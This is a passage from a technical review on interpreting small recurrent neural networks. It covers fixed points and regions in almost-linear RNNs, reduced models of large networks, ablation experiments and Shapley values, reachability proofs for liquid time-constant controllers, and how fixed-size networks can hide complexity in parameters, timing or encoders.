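where $A$ and $W$ are tables of weights and $b$ is constant. The function $\phi$ leaves most units unchanged and sets negative values to zero in a chosen few. Each of these nonlinear units is either on (positive) or off, and the pattern of on and off units labels a region of the state space. Within one region the network is exactly linear, so it has at most one isolated fixed point there, and a formula gives its position.

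A single nonlinear unit is enough to illustrate this:

$$z_t = 0.5\,z_{t-1} + \max(0, z_{t-1}) - 0.5$$

When the unit is off, the rule is $0.5z - 0.5$, with a fixed point at −1. When it is on, the rule is $1.5z - 0.5$, with a fixed point at 1. In discrete time, a fixed point is stable if each step shrinks disturbances. Each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.5 near −1, so that point is stable, and by 1.5 near 1, so that point is unstable. A unit that starts below 1, for example at 0.8, therefore approaches −1, while one that starts above 1, for example at 1.2, grows without limit.

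*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) notes that a network has $2^M$ regions if all $M$ units are nonlinear and $2^P$ if only $P$ of them are. A network of 20 units has about a million regions in the standard design, where all are nonlinear, but only four if two are. Brenner and colleagues applied their method to the Lorenz and Rössler systems, which are well-known examples of chaos. From the data alone, the networks recovered the simplest piecewise linear descriptions that mathematicians already knew.

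An analyst can list the regions a network visits and draw an arrow for every observed transition. The result looks like a finite-state machine, but the network's equations set the region boundaries, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how close two hidden states must be to count as the same. The graph summarises the network but cannot replace it, because two points in the same region can leave it for different regions.

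In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) show that, under mild conditions, a network that reproduces $Q$ separate fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions, and therefore at least $\log_2 Q$ nonlinear units, rounded up. For example, a network that reproduces a chaotic electrical circuit with five fixed points needs at least five regions and three nonlinear units.

But training a network of the minimum size often fails. Tamura and Tanaka therefore train a larger one, with ten nonlinear units in the circuit example, and make the units linear one at a time. Each change merges neighbouring regions, and they rule out any that would merge two regions with different fixed points. They then retrain the smaller network, starting from the larger one's weights. This procedure found minimal networks far more often than direct training did, so a designer who wants a small network that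 is easier to interpret may do better to train a large one first.

Almost-linear networks take the opposite approach from the LTC neuron by making most units less expressive than ordinary ones. Brenner and Koppe (2026) report in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* that networks with few nonlinear units often match or outperform fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or the task involves switching between linear rules.

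Expressive units can still allow exact analysis if their nonlinearity is made of straight pieces. Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gave each unit a sum of several bent lines, loosely modelled on the branches of a nerve cell. Brenner (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Dynamical Systems Models from Multimodal Empirical Time Series*, explains that these richer units allow models with far fewer dimensions, while a formula still gives the fixed points. LTC neurons have a smooth curve at every synapse, so a controller built from them is not exactly linear anywhere, and an analyst has to search for its fixed points numerically.

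### Reducing a large network after training

Neuroscientists more often train a network of a hundred or more neurons and then look for a few variables that describe it. In the approach David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced in 2013, a computer searches the state space for fixed points and for slow points, where the hidden state changes very little. The analyst then linearises the dynamics around these points, as in a small network.

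Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that the analyst has to choose how slow a slow point must be. In the one-neuron example with $w = 0.99$ and no input, the only fixed point is 0, but the neuron drifts towards it with a time constant of 100 seconds. If the analyst accepts speeds up to 0.002 per second, every value between −0.13 and 0.13 is a slow point. With a limit of 0.0005, the range shrinks to about ±0.05. In either case, the slow range is easy to mistake for a row of fixed points that could store any value permanently.

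Marraffa and colleagues use spectral submanifolds instead. These are curved lines or surfaces that pass through a fixed point along the directions in which nearby states return to it most slowly or move away from it. Nearby states move quickly onto such a surface and then slowly along it. A state on the surface stays there, so the motion on it is a smaller dynamical system. The researchers simulate the trained network, then fit one polynomial to the shape of the surface and another to the motion along it.

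They first applied this to a network of 100 neurons that receives two signals and a cue indicating which one to judge. One variable and a polynomial of degree five were enough to reproduce the network's decisions. While the signal is on, this variable has two stable fixed points, one for each answer, and an unstable one between them. Changing the signal moves the unstable point so that most starting states lie on the side of the correct answer. The signal's direct push matters less than one would expect. For one weak signal, it was towards the wrong answer, but the network still reached the right one.

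The second network, also with 100 neurons, produces a wave whose frequency depends on the input. This network reduced to two variables that circle indefinitely. For a target of 1.90 cycles per second, the full network produced 1.91 and the reduced model 1.92. The reduced model followed the full network's path less closely than the decision network's reduced model did, with an error of about 0.5 compared with 0.03. This may be because the small difference in frequency gradually puts the two waves out of step.

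The third network has 256 neurons and must remember an angle. Earlier researchers had described its memory as a ring of slow points, one for each angle. Marraffa and colleagues found a closed loop with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and slow paths from the unstable one to the stable one. Unlike the earlier description, this implies that almost every remembered angle should drift towards the same value if the delay is long enough.

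The method needs at least one known fixed point, and each reduced model holds for a constant input or a limited range of inputs. The variables in a reduced model are mixtures of all the neurons, so the model can explain a decision without identifying a role for any single neuron.

### A network whose fixed point explains little

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found a case where the standard procedure fails at its first step. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each of which makes some outputs more likely than others. The researchers trained ordinary recurrent networks, mostly with 150 neurons, to turn random noise into outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model.

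With the input held at zero, the networks had a single fixed point, where all activity ended. One might have expected a fixed point for each state of the Markov model. With noise, the activity circled around a closed path, moving slowly through regions that each favoured one output and quickly between them. Holding the input constant removes the noise that keeps the network moving, so a phase portrait drawn with constant input leaves out the behaviour the analyst wants to explain.

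Torre and colleagues instead started many short simulations from each part of the state space and recorded how long the favoured output lasted and how much the paths spread. In the slow regions, noise determined where the activity went. Once the activity crossed a boundary, it followed almost the same path to the next region every time.

The researchers then traced the switching to particular neurons. In a network that imitated a two-state model, six "kick neurons" formed two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. Two larger populations accumulated the noise and pushed the kick neurons towards their threshold. Silencing the kick neurons kept the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Changing other neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations did not stop the switching.

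This result weakens the argument that only small networks can be explained neuron by neuron, because an experiment confirmed that six of the 150 neurons had a clear role. But the researchers found those six only after working out how the state of the whole network changed over time, and a smaller network would have had fewer candidates to examine.

### Active dimensions and neurons

Whether someone can draw a network's behaviour depends on the number of active dimensions, meaning the number of variables needed to predict the next state from the present one and the input. This can be much smaller than the number of neurons. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) restricted the connections so that activity stays within a flat, low-dimensional part of the state space, and activity that starts outside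 it decays towards it. They could therefore train networks of hundreds of neurons to model systems with only two or three variables, including a noisy version of the Lorenz system.

| Network | Neurons | Variables in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey's choices (Ji-An and colleagues) | 2 | 2 |
| Van der Pol oscillator (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues) | 64 | 2 |
| Choosing between two signals (Marraffa and colleagues) | 100 | 1 |
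| Remembering an angle (Marraffa and colleagues) | 256 | 2 |
| Lorenz system (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues) | 512 | 3 |

If each neuron carries only one number, a network with few neurons has a state with few dimensions, but that state can be drawn directly only up to about three dimensions. A 19-neuron controller is well past that limit, so drawing its dynamics requires dimensionality reduction, just as it does for a 100-neuron network. Going from 100 neurons to 19 therefore makes drawing the dynamics easier by much less than going from 19 to 2.

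Tiny networks still have an advantage over reduced models of large ones. The phase portrait of a two-unit network is exact and covers every state, and its axes can be the units themselves. A reduced model of a large network approximates the states that occurred in the simulations, and researchers have to check it again when the inputs change.

A system with few dimensions can also have a complicated rule of motion. The Lorenz network's three variables follow a formula with 512 nonlinear terms, one per neuron. A person can look at the resulting arrows but would learn little from reading the formula. Ji-An and colleagues similarly distinguish the number of variables in a model from the complexity of the function that updates them.

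Hasani's finding that one principal component accounts for 92% of the activity in the 19-neuron driving controller suggests but does not establish that the controller has few active dimensions. A direction in which the activity varies little can still determine what happens next. For example, at an unstable point between two decisions, a tiny difference decides the outcome. An analyst could easily test for this directly by freezing the encoder's 32 features at values recorded in a bend, starting the controller from many different hidden states, and plotting the change in the first component against its value. A single curve would mean that one variable is enough for that input. If the plot showed several parallel curves instead, the change would also depend on something else in the hidden state, and the analyst could then look for the neurons that carry it.

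## Testing an explanation by intervention and by proof

Most explanations of the parking and driving controllers come from recordings of the networks running without intervention. A recording can suggest what a neuron does, but determining whether the network needs that neuron to do it requires an experiment on the network or a proof about its equations.

### Why correlation is not enough

Like AVD in the parking circuit, a neuron may control a movement or merely follow it. It may follow the movement because it receives the same input as the controlling neurons, while its own outgoing synapses are too weak to affect it. In a moving car, a neuron with no influence on the steering can also follow it closely because the steering command turns the car, which changes the camera image and therefore the neuron's activity.

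The same problem arises in much larger networks. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examines models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and finds neurons that correspond to concepts such as "fast" and "up". Because this correspondence does not prove that the concepts influence the robot, the researchers set groups of these neurons to fixed values to try to change how the robot moves.

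### How to run an ablation

Ablation means silencing or freezing a neuron to see what changes. Hasani described command neuron 1 of the 2020 driving network as active on straights and off in left turns. An analyst could test that description as follows:

1. Write down a prediction. If the neuron helps to steer on straights, holding it at its "off" value should disturb the car there and leave left turns unchanged.
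2. Hold the neuron at that value and leave the rest of the network alone.
3. Run the car again in a simulator, with the same starting positions and the same noise as in the undisturbed runs.
4. Compare the two sets of runs on straights and in left turns separately.

The left turns serve as a control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a study of a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, includes a similar control in each test. It uses 1,000 boards, each with two cells that have only one possible digit. When the researchers fixed the neurons linked to one cell at their average values, the correct digit's score for that cell fell by 11.4 on a logarithmic scale, and its probability fell by 0.59. The correct digit's score for the other cell rose by only 0.66. Damage to the network as a whole would have lowered both scores.

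The choice of replacement value matters more for LTC neurons than for ordinary ones, because a voltage of 0 does not necessarily mean "off". If the sending neuron is set to 0, a synapse with a slope of 10 and a threshold of 0.5 is less than 1% open, but one with a slope of −10 and the same threshold is more than 99% open. Cutting the synapses instead removes their conductance, which slows the receiving neuron down. Holding the sending neuron at its average value avoids both problems, unless it is always either fully on or fully off and so never takes that value in normal driving.

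The closed loop can also hide an ablation's effect. If the ablation makes the car drift to the right, the camera registers the drift and the other neurons correct it, so the car may only drive 20 centimetres off centre, which a crash count would miss. The analyst should therefore also measure the car's position and replay recorded encoder features to the altered controller, which shows the effect on the steering command before the loop can compensate.

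### Trying every combination

A controller with 19 neurons has $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ subsets of neurons, and an experimenter could in principle silence each subset in turn. If a simulated drive takes 100 seconds, this would take one computer about 20 months, or 100 computers about six days. The controller can't steer without its motor neuron, so the experimenter could skip the subsets that contain it, which would halve the work.

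The larger networks in the road test have 64 neurons, which gives about 18 billion billion subsets. A network with a thousand neurons has 499,500 pairs, and its total number of subsets has 302 digits. The count for 19 neurons assumes a single replacement value for each silenced neuron. Trying a low, an average and a high value for each would give about 275 billion combinations, so testing every subset of the 19 neurons with a single value covers only one kind of intervention.

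The combinations matter because neurons can back each other up. Suppose a motor neuron has a leak conductance of 1 and a resting voltage of 0. In left bends, command neurons A and B each open a synapse onto it with a conductance of 9 and a reversal potential of 1. The motor neuron settles at the open conductance divided by the total conductance:

| Silenced | Motor neuron's voltage |
|---|---|
| None | 18/19 = 0.95 |
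| A | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| B | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| A and B | 0 |

Silencing either neuron lowers the voltage by 5%, which an analyst might dismiss as unimportant. Silencing both stops the car from turning left.

Single ablations can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. Suppose A and B instead cancel each other, like the opposed synapses described earlier, with conductances of 2 and reversal potentials of 1 and −1. Silencing only one of them moves the motor neuron from 0 to either 0.67 or −0.67, so both look vital, but silencing both leaves it at 0.

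The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, can summarise the results if they are available for every subset. It is the average change from restoring a given neuron when the analyst restores the neurons one at a time, in every possible order. In the table, A adds 0.90 if it comes before B and 0.05 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.475. B has the same value, and the two sum to the full 0.95. An analyst could calculate these values exactly for 19 neurons but would have to estimate them from a sample of orders for a thousand neurons.

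A less complete design silences the suspected neurons one at a time and then all together. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) does this with six neurons of a language model and compares the original and altered models on the same questions. Three such ablations would reveal the redundancy between the two neurons in the table.

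The worm's tap-withdrawal circuit may contain some redundancy. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues, 2015) analyses a mathematical model of the circuit with different neurons removed. Without ALM, a touch sensor at the front of the worm, the model can still respond to a tap by moving backwards. With AVM, another front touch sensor, removed as well, the researchers found no backward movement at any synapse strength they examined, so AVM can replace ALM in the model. It apparently can't in the animal, because when biologists destroyed ALM in real worms with a laser, the worms tended to speed up forwards instead. Removing neurons from a model tests an explanation of the model, but finding out whether the model matches the worm takes separate experiments.

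### Predicting which LSTM cells matter

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, tried to predict the results of ablations. They took each LSTM cell out of a trained network, keeping its weights, and gave it two artificial inputs, a jump from 0 to 1 and a sine wave. For the jump, they measured how much the cell's output changed and how long it took to settle. For the wave, they measured the output's size, its frequency and its correlation with the input. They expected the cells with the strongest responses to matter most to the network.

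In a 64-cell network that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, the settling times were useful for predicting when cells would react. When the researchers sorted the cells by settling time and showed the network a 6, the cells with short settling times reacted almost at once and the others later.

They then trained networks of 128 cells on four kinds of data and silenced one cell at a time. The table gives the average response of the cells in each network and the spread between cells.

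| Data | Output change after jump | Size of wave response | Damage from silencing one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | Greater for strongly responding cells |
| Carbon dioxide levels | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | Greater for strongly responding cells |
| Share prices | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | Greater for cells with extreme responses |
| Protein structure | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | About the same for all cells |

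Hasani and colleagues count all four results as confirmation. For the protein network, they argue that the measures had predicted cells of equal importance. But the table shows that the protein cells' responses to the jump vary almost as much as the digit cells' do, so the measures should have predicted large differences in importance. The responses vary least in the carbon dioxide network, where the ranking did work.

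Redundancy could explain the protein result, because two cells that do the same job may both respond strongly in isolation even though the network can do without either one. Silencing pairs of cells would test this. The evidence for the other networks consists of smoothed trend lines without correlation coefficients. It suggests that strongly responding cells matter more on average, but does not show how well the measures predict a particular cell's importance.

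The researchers also varied the size of the networks from 32 to 320 cells. A cell's response to the wave was roughly inversely proportional to the number of cells, so a cell in a 64-cell network would respond about 30% as strongly as one in a 19-cell network. If the effect of an ablation shrinks equally, detecting it against the same random variation would take about 11 times as many runs. A small network would then need fewer ablations and fewer repetitions of each.

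### Few ablations of liquid networks

In his thesis, Hasani presents liquid networks as a way to design interpretable networks, and the response measures with their ablations as a way to interpret existing ones. Few ablations of liquid networks have been published, although it would be natural to combine the two approaches. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have silenced the neurons of a trained liquid network one by one and rerun the task.

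The 2026 comparison of nine cell types by Farsang and Grosu relies on correlations and saliency maps. Their "ablations" remove or add a feature of the cell's equation before training. For example, they built one version of the LC cell, which they consider biologically implausible, solely to test what separate curves for each synapse contribute. Their simulator already runs the closed loop, so silencing each neuron in turn on the one-kilometre route would take only 19 more drives per network and season. Until somebody does this, the roles assigned to neurons in liquid driving networks remain hypotheses. Among the recurrent networks discussed so far, the best-tested roles are those of the six "kick neurons" that Torre and colleagues both silenced and amplified in a network of 150 ordinary neurons.

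### Bounding every reachable state

An ablation experiment covers only the drives that somebody runs. Reachability analysis covers every drive from a given set of starting states by calculating a region that contains every state the system could be in at each moment. Together, these regions form a tube. The system cannot reach a dangerous state that lies outside the tube. Finding one inside is inconclusive, because the tube also contains states that the system never enters.

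The method can test any explanation that is a claim about states. In the worm model, moving backwards after a tap means that AVA's voltage exceeds AVB's. If this holds everywhere in the tube for the relevant period, the circuit must move the worm backwards.

Keeping the tube narrow is difficult. In the self-exciting neuron from the analysis of phase portraits, $dh/dt = -h + \tanh(2h)$, the distance between two nearby states can grow by a factor of at most $e$ (about 2.72) per second. A tool that assumes this maximum growth throughout turns a starting uncertainty of 0.001 into 22 after ten seconds, although the neuron's value never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The wrapping effect also widens the tube. If a tool encloses the states in a box at every step and the box turns by 45 degrees each time, each new box has to be 41% wider than the last. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide,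 even if the true set of states has not grown at all.

### From the worm to a pole on a cart

The 2015 worm model has nine neurons. Islam and colleagues treated uncertain synapse strengths as extra variables that never change, so one calculation covers a whole family of circuits. They varied the strength of the electrical synapses of the neuron AVM from 10 to 1,000. They proved that the model moves backwards for values above about 47 and accelerates forwards for values below about 16. They could not determine what it does for values in between. The proof of backward movement took about an hour.

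They point out that the range for moving backwards is much wider, which fits experiments in which 98% of intact worms moved backwards. But the width depends on the scale, and on the one used in the calculation, 10 divided by the synapse strength, the range for speeding up is wider (0.37 compared with 0.20). Neither width can be turned into a probability without knowing how synapse strengths vary among worms.

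Islam, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic reachability analysis of the tap withdrawal circuit in caenorhabditis elegans*, therefore estimated the probabilities of the circuit's responses directly. They combined statistical sampling of the uncertain parameters with a procedure that checks, up to a small numerical error, whether the circuit can produce a response within a limited time. Their estimates matched experiments on four groups of worms with neurons removed. The researchers also predicted the responses of two groups that the original experimenters had not considered, giving biologists a way to disprove the model.

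A proof about an artificial controller has to include the system the network controls. In *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020) analysed an LTC network of eight neurons that balances a pole on a cart. The eight neurons, the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed give 12 variables. Their tool bounded every state for 0.57 seconds. This was longer than either of the two established tools they compared it with, but far too short to show that the pole stays up.

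### How GoTube works

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, extended this to ten seconds by accepting a statistical guarantee. They built on a theory from *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020), which they found too slow in practice even for a simple model of a car. Their method starts with a ball of possible starting states:

1. Choose random points on the surface of the ball. The surface is enough, because the states that start there always enclose those that start inside.
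2. Simulate the paths from the centre and from each point up to the time of interest.
3. Find the largest distance $\bar m$ between a point's path and the centre's path. Multiply it by a safety factor $\mu$, for example 1.1, to get the radius of the new ball.
4. Around each starting point, calculate a cap, which is a patch of the surface whose paths very probably stay inside the new ball.
5. Add more points until the caps cover enough of the surface for the desired confidence.

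The radius $r$ of a cap follows from

$$\mu\bar m - d = \lambda r + \Delta\lambda\, r^2$$

where $d$ is the distance of the point's path from the centre's path. The factor $\lambda$ measures how strongly the system stretches small differences near that point, and $\Delta\lambda$ is a statistical estimate of how quickly this factor changes from place to place. If $\bar m = 1$, $\mu = 1.1$, $d = 0.9$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\Delta\lambda = 10$, the cap has a radius of 0.073. A point whose path stays closer to the centre gets a larger cap, so the method needs fewer points there.

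| Analysis | System | Variables | Time covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, 2015 | Worm circuit | 9 | A period after the tap | Every state |
| Gruenbacher and colleagues, 2020 | LTC network and pole | 12 | 0.57 s | Every state |
| Gruenbacher and colleagues, 2022 | LTC network and pole | 12 | 10 s | 95% confidence |
| Gruenbacher and colleagues, 2022 | CT-RNN without a task to control | 16 | 2 s | Statistical |

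For the LTC network and pole, GoTube's balls had an average volume of $8.7 \times 10^{-21}$ over the ten seconds. In 12 dimensions, that volume corresponds to a radius of about 0.02, roughly 200 times the starting radius of 0.0001. If the whole radius fell on the pole's angle, it would amount to just over one degree, so the bound is still useful.

The 95% confidence applies to the ball at each moment separately. For 95% confidence in a whole tube of 100 balls, the safest calculation requires 99.95% for each ball. Another weakness of the LTC result is that the controller's equation, as printed in 2020, has no term through which the cart or pole could influence the neurons. This is probably a printing omission, but if the tools analysed the equation as printed, their bounds apply to a controller that does not respond to the cart or pole.

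Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. A 19-neuron driving controller already has more variables than their largest example, even without the car's variables, so having few neurons matters even more for proofs than for ablations. *TubeDAgger* (2025) instead uses GoTube during training, to bound the states that an expert controller visits. It aims to reduce how often the expert has to step in while another controller learns.

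### What the encoder leaves open

The pole is a convenient test because textbook equations describe how it moves and the controller is meant to receive its angle directly. A driving controller depends on the encoder's features instead. A proof about the closed loop would need equations that turn the car's position into a camera image, including shadows and snow, and then into features. Without them, a proof can only show that if the features stay within certain ranges, the steering stays within certain limits.

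Suppose someone proves that the car steers almost straight ahead whenever feature 14 is between 0.4 and 0.6. If snow pushes the feature to 0.9, the proof no longer applies. It is worse if the encoder misses the edge of the road on a snow-covered bend and feature 14 stays at 0.5. The proof then still applies, so the controller steers almost straight ahead and the car leaves the road.

One can prove a weaker result without imposing conditions on the features. Hasani and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTC neuron's voltage stays within certain limits for any input, and therefore with any encoder, but these limits do not rule out the network steering sharply left on a straight road.

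Researchers can also try to verify the encoder. As Gruenbacher and colleagues explain, most complete verification methods handle small to medium-sized feedforward networks that are piecewise linear. Such a method might prove that the encoder's features for one recorded image barely change when every pixel changes slightly. Together with a proof about the controller, this would guarantee the steering command for that image and its close variants, given a known hidden state. The two proofs would not cover unphotographed roads or show that the command for the original image was right.

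A monitor in the car could at least check whether the features stay within the ranges covered by the proof and hand control to the driver when they don't. It would do so in the snow that pushes feature 14 to 0.9, but not on the bend where the feature stays at 0.5.

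## Where the complexity goes when neurons are few

Having few neurons reduces the work needed for ablations and proofs, but it does not limit how complicated a network's computation can be. A network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function, and a single neuron with suitable feedback can emulate a deep network. The complexity is then in the digits of the parameters, the timing of the signals, the neuron itself, or an encoder that isn't included in the neuron count.

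### Any function from a fixed number of neurons

The usual approximation theorems allow the number of neurons to grow as the permitted error shrinks. In 1999, Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that this growth is unnecessary if the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its weighted sum is chosen suitably. With one particular smooth, steadily rising S-shaped curve, a network can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy using a number of neurons that depends only on the number of inputs (result as stated in Yarotsky, 2021, *Elementary superexpressive activations*).

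From a distance this curve looks much like the logistic curve, but it contains an infinite list of polynomials. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) explain the construction in *Deep Network Approximation*. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be numbered, and any continuous function on an interval can be approximated as closely as we like by one of them. Maiorov and Pinkus built a slightly distorted copy of polynomial number $k$ into the stretch of the curve between $4k$ and $4k+2$. To use polynomial number 1,000,000, the network shifts its input by 4,000,001 and then removes the distortion. Three hidden neurons are enough for a function of one variable. An analyst who found the bias of 4,000,001 could work out the polynomial's number but would learn nothing about the function from it.

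No practical algorithm computes that curve, so later researchers looked for simpler ones. Yarotsky showed that sine and arcsine together are enough. Shen and colleagues found a single simple curve that works, a zigzag for positive inputs and $x/(1+|x|)$ for negative ones. Their network for $d$ inputs has 11 hidden layers of at most $36d(2d+1)$ neurons, and for one input, 5 layers of 36 neurons are enough. This is large compared with the driving controller, whose 32 features would require 74,880 neurons per layer. But the network's size doesn't grow with the complexity of the function or the accuracy required. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the guarantee to the function's slopes.

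### Packing many values into one number

If the curve and the number of neurons are both fixed, networks for different functions can differ only in their parameters. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Chinese remainder theorem to store the necessary information in those parameters. For example, the number 23 stores the list 2, 3, 2, which can be recovered by dividing 23 by 3, 5 and 7 and taking the remainders. Changing the middle value to 4 changes the stored number to 44. The paper's network divides the input range into small cells, gives each cell its own divisor, and uses the remainder to set the function's approximate value there.

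They also calculate how large the parameters may have to be. To approximate a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose values and slope stay between −1 and 1, with an error of at most 0.1, the construction needs 20 cells and 40 possible levels for the value in each. A plain table of these values would take 106 bits, while the bound on the largest parameter is about 1,390 bits, or roughly 420 decimal digits. Halving the permitted error raises the bound to about 6,800 bits. The network still has only five layers of at most four neurons, but its description can be far longer than the table it replaces.

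Shen and colleagues pack the values differently. Their zigzag $\sigma_1$ is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers. They prove that by choosing a single parameter $w$, one can bring the $K$ numbers

$$\sigma_1\!\left(\frac{w}{\pi+1}\right),\quad \sigma_1\!\left(\frac{w}{\pi+2}\right),\quad \dots,\quad \sigma_1\!\left(\frac{w}{\pi+K}\right)$$

as close as one likes to any $K$ values between 0 and 1. With $w = 57.1$, the first two are 0.21 and 0.89. Raising $w$ by 1 changes them to 0.03 and 0.70, so the size of $w$ has no meaning of its own, unlike the conductance of a synapse.

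Storing more values requires more digits. A value between 0 and 1 that has to be right to within 0.01 is a choice among about 50 possibilities. Ten such values have about $10^{17}$ combinations, so $w$ needs about 17 significant digits, one more than a standard 64-bit floating-point number reliably holds. Shen and colleagues call this the "curse of memory". They address it by adding neurons, which can reduce a large parameter to roughly its square root and so halve its digits. Neurons can therefore replace digits to some extent, and they are easier to study because an analyst can silence one neuron and leave the others alone, while changing one digit of $w$ can change every stored value.

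Ordinary training is unlikely to find such parameters. Yarotsky judges that searching for a suitable value is infeasible in practice, even for a fairly small number of stored values. Fan and colleagues cite later work that trained networks with curves of this kind, but a network can train well without using the extreme parameters in the proofs. The theorems show what is possible with few neurons, but they don't establish what a particular trained network has done.

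### One neuron in place of a deep network

Complexity can also move into time. Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks using a Single Neuron*, replace a whole feedforward network with one neuron that receives its own earlier outputs:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\alpha x + f\Big(J(t) + b(t) + \sum_d M_d(t)\,x(t-\tau_d)\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the input and $b$ is a bias that changes over time. Each feedback loop $d$ returns the neuron's output after a delay $\tau_d$, multiplied by a strength $M_d(t)$ that also changes over time.

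Suppose the single neuron replaces a network with two layers of three neurons. It acts as each of the six in turn, one per time slot. In slot 4 it acts as the first neuron of the second layer, which receives the outputs from slots 1, 2 and 3 through loops with delays of three, two and one slots. In slot 6 the same outputs arrive through delays of five, four and three slots. Five loops therefore provide every connection. Layers of $N$ neurons require $2N-1$ loops, however many layers there are.

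If the slots are long enough for the neuron to settle in each, the result matches the original network's. With shorter slots, part of each value carries over into the next slot, and the training method must allow for this. Stelzer and colleagues simulated a version that imitated two layers of 100 neurons, which classified 98.5% of handwritten digits correctly. A version with three such layers reached 51.4% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Going by the sizes they give, the digit network has about 85,000 adjustable numbers, slightly more than the 19-neuron driving system including its encoder.

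Physical devices already use a simpler form of this idea. *Optoelectronic Reservoir Computing with an On-Chip True-Time-Delay Element* (2026) describes a single node whose delay loop runs partly through a chip. The node acts as many virtual neurons in succession, and training adjusts only the output layer.

The neuron in the digit network changes roles 200 times per image, so no single role describes it. Silencing it stops the whole computation, so an ablation would have to target particular moments. The system's state is also much larger than one would expect from the number of neurons. Predicting what the neuron will do next requires its entire output as far back as the longest delay, and Stelzer and colleagues note that the state space has infinitely many dimensions. A phase portrait with one axis for the neuron's current value would leave out almost everything that determines its next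 value.

### Complexity inside the neuron

A neuron can be complicated even without any loops outside it. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured this complexity by training artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a simulated nerve cell would fire.

They began with the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time, and fires when it reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted the neuron's firing almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The unit's weights were also easy to interpret. They were positive for excitatory inputs and negative for inhibitory ones, and they shrank exponentially for older inputs, at a rate that could be used to calculate the neuron's time constant.

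The second target was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, including all its branches. Beniaguev and colleagues tried deep and wide fully connected networks and found none that imitated it well. A convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels did, scoring 0.991. The researchers' institute, ELSC, puts the size of this network at 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons for one cortical neuron in its *In the Spotlight*.

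Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels whose current depends on the local voltage. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing, and each branch can do part of the computation on its own. A network of ten such cells would have few neurons, but its equations would be very hard to read. Beniaguev and colleagues say the same of the detailed simulation, which consists of thousands of coupled equations.

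The figure of 600 to 900 depends partly on the imitating network, since one with units better suited to the task might need fewer of them. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced the richer unit mentioned earlier, an efficient and expressive neuron model for tasks that depend on events long past. The model is phenomenological, meaning it reproduces how a neuron behaves without modelling the membrane. Such a model can reduce the neuron count, but an analyst cannot assume that its internal values are conductances or reversal potentials.

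An internally rich neuron can also have several roles at once. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that single biological neurons typically encode several concepts; dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to an event's value and to how much it stands out. Ba's group developed an artificial network to separate these overlapping responses. If researchers need a second network to interpret one neuron, having few neurons saves them less work than it appears to.

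### Six neurons and an encoder

*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) keeps its neuron count low in a different way, by splitting the game player into an encoder, which turns the screen into features, and a tiny network that chooses the moves. On ten Atari games, the results were comparable to those of deep networks with up to a hundred times as many neurons and connections. The move-choosing network has no hidden layer, so all its neurons are output neurons and their purpose is clear from the start. We still have to explain why the features favoured one move over another.

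The driving system has the same division, with 79,420 parameters in its encoder. In an extreme case, an encoder could be trained to output only the correct steering command, which a one-neuron controller would then pass on. Understanding the controller's role perfectly would show us nothing about why the car turned.

An analyst could test how close a real system is to this extreme by fitting a weighted sum of the 32 features to the recorded steering commands. If this formula predicts the steering almost as well as the controller does, the encoder has already done most of the computation that determines the steering, and interpreting the 19 neurons would reveal little about the decision. The formula's error on each frame would also show where the controller's memory matters, because the formula has no memory.

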